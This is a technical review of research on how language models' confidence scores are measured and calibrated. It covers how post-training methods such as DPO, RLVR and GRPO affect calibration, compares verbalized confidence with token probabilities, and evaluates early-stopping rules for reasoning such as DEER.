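Token probabilities apply to specific wordings, and one answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that, asked for the capital of France, may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. The model will then name Paris 95% of the time, but a rule that stops reasoning when a single wording reaches a probability of 0.9 would let it continue, because no wording exceeds 0.45.

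The split can also cause a wrong answer to rank above the right one. On a harder question, the right answer might have a total probability of 0.60, divided equally among three wordings, while a wrong answer has 0.40 in a single wording. Each wording of the right answer then scores 0.20, half the wrong answer's score.

A prompt such as "Final answer:" removes much of this variation, and multiple-choice letters remove nearly all of it. Some probability still goes to tokens outside the options, such as the first word of an explanation. Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of the chosen label by the total for all valid labels. If A has 0.45, B has 0.05 and other tokens share the rest, the score for A rises from 0.45 to 0.90. On their classification tasks, the corrected score ranked answers better than the raw score for every model, improving AUROC by up to 33.1%.

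### The theory of semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues developed a theory of when a model should be calibrated about the meaning of its answers. It starts from a collapsing function $B$, which assigns every possible output $z$ to question $x$ to one of a set of classes. For open-ended questions, a second language model does this by extracting a short answer from each output and grouping the equivalent ones. The probability of class $k$ is the sum over all the texts in it:

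$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely class, which is 0.95 in the Paris example. Adding up the probabilities of every possible text is infeasible, so the estimate is the share of 50 sampled answers that fall in the most common class. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7, the most likely class is right 70% of the time.

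Pretraining operates on tokens and never uses such classes, so it is not obvious why it should produce this kind of calibration. The argument is that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a group of questions but answers only 60% of them correctly. Multiplying the probability of every text in the top class by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, lowers the confidence to 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on this confidence then falls from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that the model can easily learn.

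Whether the model can learn this depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers rarer it has to change the probability of its first token, before it has written any answer. To do that, it must be able to predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among the classes, though it does not need to know which class is correct. Calibration should emerge when the model can make this prediction. The theorem about the loss is fully proved, but the other steps rest on proofs of weaker claims, and Nakkiran and colleagues call the whole mechanism a conjecture.

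The argument predicts that base models are semantically calibrated when they answer directly, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought can each break this calibration. Reinforcement learning can break it because the argument depends on the cross-entropy loss. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can break it because a model that needs to reason usually can't predict beforehand what answer it will reach.

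### Tests of the three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on four families of models, from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on school mathematics, competition-level mathematics, trivia and difficult factual questions. Each model answered in a short phrase, in a full sentence, or after a chain of thought.

Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Answering in a phrase or a sentence also made little difference to calibration, as one would expect if models are calibrated on the meaning of an answer.

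Many models that had gone through further training were overconfident. The closest comparison is between three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was the version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training with the cross-entropy loss on example responses. The version that had SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, was not well calibrated. DPO is not strictly reinforcement learning, so this result is evidence about the loss function more than about reinforcement learning itself, and it comes from a single family of models.

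The third prediction also held on mathematics. Base models were calibrated when they answered immediately and underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but often well short of unanimous. For example, if 30 of 50 traces reach 109 and the rest scatter, the semantic confidence is 0.6. That is far too low as the probability that the most common answer is correct, but a fair estimate of the chance that one new trace will end correctly. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder mathematics.

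The researchers also tested the condition directly. They trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. The better a module could learn to predict this distribution, the lower the model's calibration error tended to be. This is the most specific evidence for the theory, although a correlation on one benchmark cannot rule out other causes.

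### Training for conversation

The contrast between base models and chat models was reported before this theory. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also looked briefly at one fine-tuned model and found it quite miscalibrated, according to *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the same loss of calibration after post-training, which is all training after pretraining. The usual post-training method at that time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer.

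Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each of their six base models with its instruction-tuned version. They tested the tuned version both with the plain prompt and with a user-assistant chat format. The table shows the ECE on MMLU.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
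| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Instruction tuning raised the ECE of every model, although it also raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The chat format made a smaller difference. Each tuned model went through several kinds of training, so this comparison cannot show which of them raised the ECE.

In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on GSM8K rose from 12.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy also fell by 3.1 points, which could account for more than half of the increase in ECE.

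Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and found most of them clearly overconfident. More accurate models were not significantly better calibrated, but their confidence was better at separating correct answers from wrong ones (the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83). GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, reached an average AUROC of 0.86, while Falcon 7B, the least accurate, was close to chance at 0.52. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 questions with known answers to choose a confidence threshold that made abstention worthwhile.

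### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reasoning models usually go through a further training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several traces for a question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded traces more likely.

The effect on confidence follows from a short calculation. Take a group of similar questions on which the model's best candidate answer is right 70% of the time and its second candidate 30% of the time. If it gives the best candidate with probability $p$, the expected reward is

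$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

The expected reward is largest at $p = 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the best candidate answer. Always giving that answer earns 0.70 on average, while giving it 70% of the time earns 0.58. Cross-entropy would have kept $p$ at 0.7, but a reward for correctness pushes it to 1, even though the answer is still correct only 70% of the time.

The same would happen to a candidate that is right 55% of the time and has a single rival that is right 45% of the time. If training reached this limit, both kinds of question would score 1, and the score would be neither calibrated nor useful for ranking them. In practice training stops earlier, so some of the ranking can remain.

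Any mixture of correct traces earns the same reward, so *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) overstates the case when it argues that the best solution for this reward puts all the probability on a single correct trace. Confidence still rose in the paper's experiments. After Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each trace's reward with the average for its group, the model's average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but a version of the ECE that counts only overconfident bins also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362.

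Some of the overconfidence may come from GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) attributes to this division the high overconfidence of models trained with GRPO to predict the probabilities of random events. Models trained on the same reward with two other algorithms were well calibrated. But that reward scored the predicted probabilities, so the result does not show that changing the algorithm would eliminate overconfidence when the reward depends only on correctness.

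### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with either SFT or GRPO on the same 500 questions. The table gives accuracy and ECE on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. Confidence is the probability of the answer token.

| Model | Before training: accuracy, ECE | SFT: accuracy, ECE | GRPO: accuracy, ECE |
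|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5%, 29.9% | 68.6%, 7.4% | 73.7%, 24.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0%, 21.0% | 79.1%, 8.8% | 81.8%, 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5%, 16.8% | 81.3%, 6.0% | 83.8%, 14.8% |

GRPO lowered the ECE here by raising accuracy while the models stayed about as confident as before. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was between 97% and 99% both before and after GRPO. These models had apparently been through reinforcement learning already, so their confidence had little room to rise.

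The models trained with SFT answered immediately, while those trained with GRPO wrote out their reasoning first. SFT's advantage in this table could therefore come from the training method or from the absence of a reasoning trace.

Xie and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3-4B across seven tasks. SFT cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while they report that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. On open-ended tasks, the confidence score was the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. The training data included these self-checks, so SFT trained the model directly on the quantity being measured. Later methods build on this result to repair calibration after reinforcement learning.

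*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) finds that in one 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, the probabilities for the first token of a response became more concentrated from SFT to DPO and again from DPO to RLVR. A model that becomes more accurate should also become more confident, so this concentration alone does not show miscalibration.

### Why the answer token looks certain after reasoning

A trace changes what the probability of an answer measures. The chance that a model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ combines two probabilities, one for each possible trace $r$ and one for the answer given that trace:

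$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and after each trace the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer that trace reached. Over many samples, the model answers A about 60% of the time, but the answer's probability within any single trace is 0.99, whether the answer is A or B. That probability does not reflect the uncertainty over which trace the model would generate.

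Yaldiz and colleagues took questions that a model had answered with a probability close to 1 and replaced the reasoning for each with a trace from another question that led to a different option. The model changed its answer to match the new trace in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and again gave its answer a probability close to 1. They conclude that when the model produces the answer token, it extracts the conclusion of the reasoning without evaluating it. In a separate test before any fine-tuning, between 95% and nearly 100% of sampled traces ended in an answer token with a probability above 0.99. RLVR can only reinforce traces that the model produces, so it had almost no traces with moderate confidence to reinforce.

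If this explanation is right, a score based on several fresh traces should be less affected. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured such a score by sampling eight responses to each question and computing how much they varied in meaning. RLVR changed the average ECE and AUROC of three models by no more than 0.02 on four sets of factual questions. The models were still far from calibrated after training, with an average ECE between 0.19 and 0.26. They had probably been instruction-tuned before RLVR, so some of that error may predate it.

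### What the scores can still rank

After RLVR, the probability of an answer is sometimes useful even when it is badly calibrated. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on two kinds of question. The probability was badly calibrated in both cases but useful in only one.

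| Training and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 |

In both cases accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.99, so nearly every answer must have had a confidence score close to 1. A threshold of 0.95 would accept almost all of them. On HotpotQA, small differences near 1 still help separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so a much stricter threshold could work better. On mathematics, no threshold would do much better than chance, although the ECE is lower.

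The effect of training on ranking also depends on where in the response it is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. They first scored how concentrated the model's probabilities were just before it began to reason, and checked whether this predicted which problems in the MATH500 benchmark it would solve. The AUROC was 0.61 for the original model, 0.58 after SFT and 0.26 after reinforcement learning. A value so far below 0.5 means that the model was usually more confident on the problems it went on to fail, so an operator would have to know to reverse the score before using it.

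The order of the training methods changed after the model had finished reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many traces for each problem, kept the 10% with the highest average confidence, and took the most common answer among those. Compared with a vote among all traces, this raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the SFT model. Confidence can therefore still help rank correct traces above incorrect ones after reinforcement learning.

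Token probabilities have also done well against a trained alternative. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) compared two confidence scores for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that pass difficult questions to a larger model. The first score, which needs no training, was the average log-probability of the small model's response. The second came from a router, a simple classifier trained on 1,000 labelled MMLU-Pro questions to predict from a question's wording whether the small model would answer it correctly. The table shows the AUROC of each score, averaged over the three models.

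| Score | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Trained router | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The router did about as well as the log-probability on the benchmark that supplied its training questions, but little better than chance on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. Nguyen attributes this to the router learning which kinds of question are hard within one benchmark, while the log-probability depends on how the model responds to each question. The router was a simplified version of a published system, so a stronger one might transfer better.

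An AUROC of 0.68 is still modest. When Nguyen sent the 20% of MMLU-Pro questions with the lowest log-probability to a larger model, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 45.3%. The larger model alone scored 78.7%, so sending a random 20% would have given about 44.4%. Sending 60% of the questions gave an accuracy of 65.1% when they were chosen by log-probability, and would have given about 61.5% if they were chosen at random.

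Nguyen's results concern ranking only. The small models answered 31% to 44% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly and 55% to 72% of TriviaQA questions. The same log-probability could therefore correspond to quite different chances of being right on the two benchmarks, so a threshold that suits one may not suit the other.

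## Confidence the model states in words

A stated confidence is ordinary text, so developers can get one, usually by asking in the prompt, even when a company withholds token probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each four-option question with a letter and a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty and 25 a pure guess. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the figures to add up to one. Other researchers ask for a digit from 0 to 9, or for a label such as "low" or "almost certain", which they match to a range of probabilities. The request can come with the question, after the answer, or partway through the trace.

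Some responses contain no usable confidence figure, and how researchers treat them affects the results. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced one set of logic questions from 230 to 86. *ConfidenceBench* counts a refusal as a random guess with a confidence of 25%.

### How a stated figure differs from a token probability

Suppose a model answers a question and then writes that it is 90% confident in the answer. If the probability of writing "90" was 0.6 and the probability of writing "95" was 0.3, a second attempt could produce a different figure. The 90% is the model's stated confidence in its answer, and nothing in the computation requires it to match the probability of the answer's tokens.

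Stated confidence may have two advantages over the answer token's probability. It applies to the answer however the answer is worded, and it can reflect doubts the model wrote earlier in the trace, whereas the token's probability tends to be high after any reasoning. But ordinary training does little to make the stated number accurate. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the number, and people who rate responses may prefer ones that sound sure.

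Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with the probability of the answer token in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two measures had similar calibration errors, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. Token probabilities were usually higher than stated confidence. They caution that the reasoning before each answer had inflated the token probabilities.

### Calibration in recent models

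Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including five reasoning models, on six question sets. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions and when judging whether a given answer was true, but most were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the type of question. The model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and an age they have already reached. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which is compared with the true probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose much less than the true probability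 did, so a stopping rule with a single threshold would tend to stop too soon on hard questions and too late on easy ones.

The reasoning models did much better on this test:

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess is right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Confidence figures that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

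The guesses were about equally good, so the difference in ECE comes almost entirely from the confidence figures. Training for reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the chat models include older and smaller ones.

*ConfidenceBench* tests 15 closed models on 200 unpublished questions about spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures do not measure calibration alone. In a separate comparison of average confidence with accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. A stopping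 rule based on such a model's stated confidence would be more likely to waste tokens than to lose accuracy.

### Guessing by the newest models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a related habit in the newest public models, which is answering when they do not know. It asks factual questions that models may decline, and calculates how often a model answers instead of declining among the questions it does not get right. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon (then open only to selected users), and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

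These rates measure how willing a model is to answer, not how confident it says it is. A model that answers every question would have a rate of 100%, even if it marked its guesses "20%" and was perfectly calibrated. The rate would be low for a model that nearly always declines when unsure, even if it claimed 99% confidence in the few wrong answers it gave.

### A narrow range of values

Models tend to use only a small part of the confidence scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidence values that a model reports before any training on confidence. They sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values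 clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

Qwen3-8B averaged 59.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.34 on eight mathematics benchmarks, and 45.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.47 on eight general ones. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94% on the mathematics benchmarks and 92% on the general ones, a drop of about 2 points compared with 14 for accuracy.

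Wang and colleagues show how much a narrow range costs. Take answers that each have a true chance $p$ of being right, and let $d$ be the distance from $p$ to the nearest value the model ever reports. Then the expected Brier score is at least

$$p(1-p) + d^2$$

If $p$ is 0.6 and the model only ever writes 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, then $d$ is at least 0.3 and the score is at least 0.33. A model that could write 0.6 would get 0.24. The values still held some information, since the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.72 on mathematics and 0.66 on the general benchmarks.

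The answer format also affects how well a score can rank answers, because a coarse scale produces more ties. Wang and colleagues compared formats for Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on mathematics questions with a calibration reward. A model without this training might respond differently to the format.

| Format | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
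| Low, medium or high | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Digit from 0 to 9 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Probability from 0 to 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The probability format ranked answers best on both groups of questions but had the worst calibration on the general questions. An operator who can use questions with known answers to set the threshold should probably prefer this format, since ranking then matters more than calibration.

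### Stopping when the model says it is almost certain

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, built a stopping rule from stated confidence alone. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. The system prompt gives the model ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). It tells the model to report high confidence only after checking its reasoning for errors and gaps.
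2. The model reasons as usual until it writes "Wait", a word that reasoning models often use before checking their work, or tries to end the trace.
3. The software pauses the model and inserts the opening of a confidence statement, so that the model has to continue with a label.
4. If the label is "Almost certain", the software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and the model writes its final answer.
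5. With any lower label, the model goes on reasoning. If it was trying to finish, the software replaces the end marker with "Wait".

Under this rule, the model is never asked for a trial answer, so the label describes the reasoning so far rather than a particular answer. The rule works without token probabilities, but the operator must be able to interrupt the trace and insert text, which customers of most closed models cannot do.

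Kim and colleagues tested the rule on three open-weight models with 32 billion parameters. The table shows averages across GPQA-Diamond and four sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023).

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, rule | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.8% | 79.2% | 9,260 | 7,512 | 19% |
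| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 81.3% | 8,148 | 6,624 | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.8% | 67.4% | 7,057 | 5,387 | 24% |

Accuracy fell in only 4 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and never by more than 1.3 points. The gains are less certain. Most of the improvement for QwQ-32B comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 76.7%. Kim and colleagues ran each of the 30 AIME problems three times, so the rise amounts to nine more correct answers out of 90. The prompt's instruction to look for errors could also have raised accuracy, regardless of when the model stopped.

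Kim and colleagues also ran DEER, a rule that uses the token probabilities of a trial answer. Neither DEER nor the rule based on labels was better for every model. With Qwen3-32B, DEER saved more tokens (31%) but lost 1.5 points of accuracy. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it saved fewer tokens (18%) but was 0.9 points more accurate than the rule based on labels.

The rule's success does not show that the labels were calibrated. Kim and colleagues report that the software rarely had to stop a model from finishing, which implies that most traces reached "Almost certain" by their end. Yet R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered only 41% of the AIME 2025 problems correctly. Unless many of its traces ran out of tokens first, the label was badly overconfident there, since it should mean at least a 90% chance of being correct. Full reasoning also reached only 41% on that benchmark, so the rule lost no accuracy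 while using 28% fewer tokens.

The threshold leaves little room for adjustment. When Kim and colleagues let QwQ-32B stop at "Highly likely" (0.8 to 0.9) on AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.0% and the traces became only 3% shorter. Lowering the threshold by another label changed little, since the model seldom used that label. An operator cannot make the rule stricter, because "Almost certain" is already the highest label.

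The rule checked the model's confidence about 55 times per trace on these problems, so it had many chances to stop because of a falsely high reading. In a variant that checked at fixed intervals, accuracy was 77.8% with a check every 1,000 tokens and 74.4% with one every 100. One would expect more frequent checks to lower accuracy, but the difference here is three answers out of 90.

Accuracy on MATH-500 dropped much more for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without a separate reasoning phase, than for the reasoning models. Kim and colleagues suggest that its stated confidence is less reliable and that it is less robust to having its reasoning cut short.

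### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

A rule of this kind would be unreliable if reasoning raised the model's confidence whether or not the answer improved. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that this happens through "hypothesis lock-in", in which the first few tokens of a trace commit the model to a hypothesis and each later token depends on text that already supports it. The trace becomes more consistent as it grows, so the model states higher confidence, even though the early commitment has already determined whether the answer is right. The same argument could apply to the probability of a trial answer.

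Hiremath and Hiremath ran a small experiment with 47 trick questions they wrote, such as whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. Prompts asked for no reasoning, two or three sentences, a step-by-step solution, or an exhaustive one with checking. Only Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, was tested in all four conditions. Of 1,368 responses, 574 were usable, leaving roughly 40 to 50 per condition. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that unsure responses may have been the most likely to lack a usable confidence figure, which would exaggerate overconfidence.

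The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Average confidence is the sum of the reported accuracy and the reported gap.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Hiremath and Hiremath base their case on the expected calibration error (ECE), which rises with light reasoning and then falls. But the ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same responses, because it averages the absolute errors of the bins, so they can't cancel. With no reasoning, the ECE would have to be at least 0.493, so the reported values can't be right for these responses. The gap halves between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, because accuracy rises by 28 points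 and confidence by only three.

*ConfidenceBench* provides modest evidence that a stronger model, GPT-5, does not become much more overconfident at higher reasoning effort. The model's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, though higher accuracy could account for some of the improvement.

Hiremath and Hiremath also propose a stopping rule, CABStop, which they have not tested. At each checkpoint, it compares the model's stated confidence with a separate estimate of accuracy, such as the share of five fresh continuations that agree with the current answer. It stops when the stated confidence exceeds the estimate by more than a set tolerance, for which they suggest 0.10. The rule is meant to stop reasoning before calibration gets worse, but it returns the current answer just when the estimate gives reason to doubt it. If the model always stated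 95% confidence and the estimate were perfect (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), CABStop would keep reasoning while the answer was right and stop at the first checkpoint where it was wrong.

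## Stopping when a trial answer looks certain

Operators who can see token probabilities can get a trial answer from the model and read its confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, instead of asking the model how sure it is. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known rule of this kind, DEER, which other researchers often use as a baseline.

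The DEER paper began by cutting R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's traces on AIME 2024 at various points and making the model answer. On about 75% of the problems, at least one cut produced the right answer, and on 36.7% this happened within the first half of the trace. Finding those points required the answer key, whereas DEER tries to find them from the model's confidence alone.

### The DEER loop

1. The model reasons until it writes "Wait".
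2. The software replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The software averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens to get a confidence score $C$.
4. If $C$ exceeds the threshold $\lambda$, usually 0.95, the software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and the model writes its response.
5. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer, and the model resumes from "Wait".

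The trigger word determines how often the rule checks a trial answer. With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, "Wait" divided each trace into an average of 34 stretches of reasoning over four benchmarks, and "Alternatively" divided it into 10. Average accuracy was 67.6% with full reasoning. With "Wait" it was 69.3% and the traces were 43% shorter, and with "Alternatively" it was 72.6% and they were 31% shorter. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer stretches leave the model with more complete reasoning when it has to answer. Fewer checks also mean fewer chances of a falsely high confidence score. The accuracy difference between the two words may be partly noise, because two of the four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

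### Averaging over the answer's tokens

In the April 2025 preprint, the confidence score is the arithmetic mean of the highest token probability at each of the answer's $n$ positions:

$$C_{\text{arith}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \max_{a} p_t(a)$$

If the model writes the trial answer by greedy decoding, the highest probability at each position belongs to the token it actually writes. The version presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, uses the geometric mean instead, according to an online summary of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*:

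$$C_{\text{geo}} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{n} \max_{a} p_t(a)\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

Its stated reason is that the geometric mean is more sensitive to low-probability tokens. The researchers' code, *DEER* (2025) on GitHub, makes this change only for Qwen3 models, which they had found overconfident. It also requires those models to write the end-of-reasoning marker by themselves after the trial answer.

Later papers do not all use the same formula for DEER's score. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes it as the plain mean, while the paper that introduced EAT, a rule discussed below, gives the geometric mean. Results for "DEER" in different papers may therefore come from slightly different rules.

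For short answers, it makes little difference whether confidence is the arithmetic or the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a trial answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60, the arithmetic mean is 0.86 and the geometric mean is 0.84. Both are below a stopping threshold of 0.95, so the model would keep reasoning. The product, which is the probability of the whole answer, is 0.59. The next rows of the table add tokens that the model is nearly certain of, such as brackets, units or digits it has already settled.

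| Tokens in the trial answer | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.60, two at 0.99 | 0.860 | 0.838 | 0.588 |
| One at 0.60, nine at 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.548 |
| One at 0.60, twelve at 0.99 | 0.960 | 0.953 | 0.532 |
| One at 0.10, twenty-two at 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.896 | 0.080 |

With ten tokens, the arithmetic mean passes 0.95 although the model assigns the whole answer a probability of only 0.55. The geometric mean passes 0.95 at thirteen tokens, so it only delays the problem. The delay is longer when one token is close to a pure guess, as in the last row. In that case, the arithmetic mean passes 0.95 for an answer with a probability of 0.08, while the geometric mean would need 56 tokens to pass.

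The geometric mean of $n$ token probabilities is above $\lambda$ exactly when their product is above $\lambda^n$. At a threshold of 0.95, a one-token answer such as a multiple-choice letter therefore needs a total probability of 0.95, while a five-token answer needs 0.77, a ten-token answer 0.60 and a twenty-token answer 0.36. Even if the probability of the whole answer were perfectly calibrated, DEER would accept long answers at a much lower chance of being right than it requires for short ones.

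There are still reasons to average the token probabilities. Their product falls with every added token, so a fixed threshold on it would almost never trigger a stop on a long answer. A low token probability can also mean that probability is split between two ways of writing the same number, such as 0.5 and 1/2.

Dilution is worst for code, where the trial answer is a whole program. Yang and colleagues observed that many of a program's tokens follow fixed patterns and have probabilities near 1, which masks the few that matter. They raised the threshold to 0.97 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With this threshold, early stopping shortened traces by 62.7% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. On the harder BigCodeBench, it shortened traces by 67.1%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

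### DEER's published results

According to the abstract of the ICLR paper by Yang and colleagues, DEER shortened traces by an average of 19.1% to 80.1% and improved accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0% in tests on 11 models and 10 benchmarks. The 80.1% figure matches the average for programming tasks. The table shows the conference version's results for three models on mathematics and science, giving accuracy with full reasoning, accuracy with DEER and, in brackets, the share of tokens saved.

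| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.6 → 90.6 (38%) | 95.1 → 95.3 (59%) | 96.7 → 96.3 (32%) |
| MATH-500 | 87.4 → 89.8 (45%) | 93.8 → 94.0 (32%) | 93.8 → 94.6 (26%) |
| AMC 2023 | 78.8 → 85.0 (35%) | 95.0 → 95.0 (33%) | 92.5 → 95.0 (15%) |
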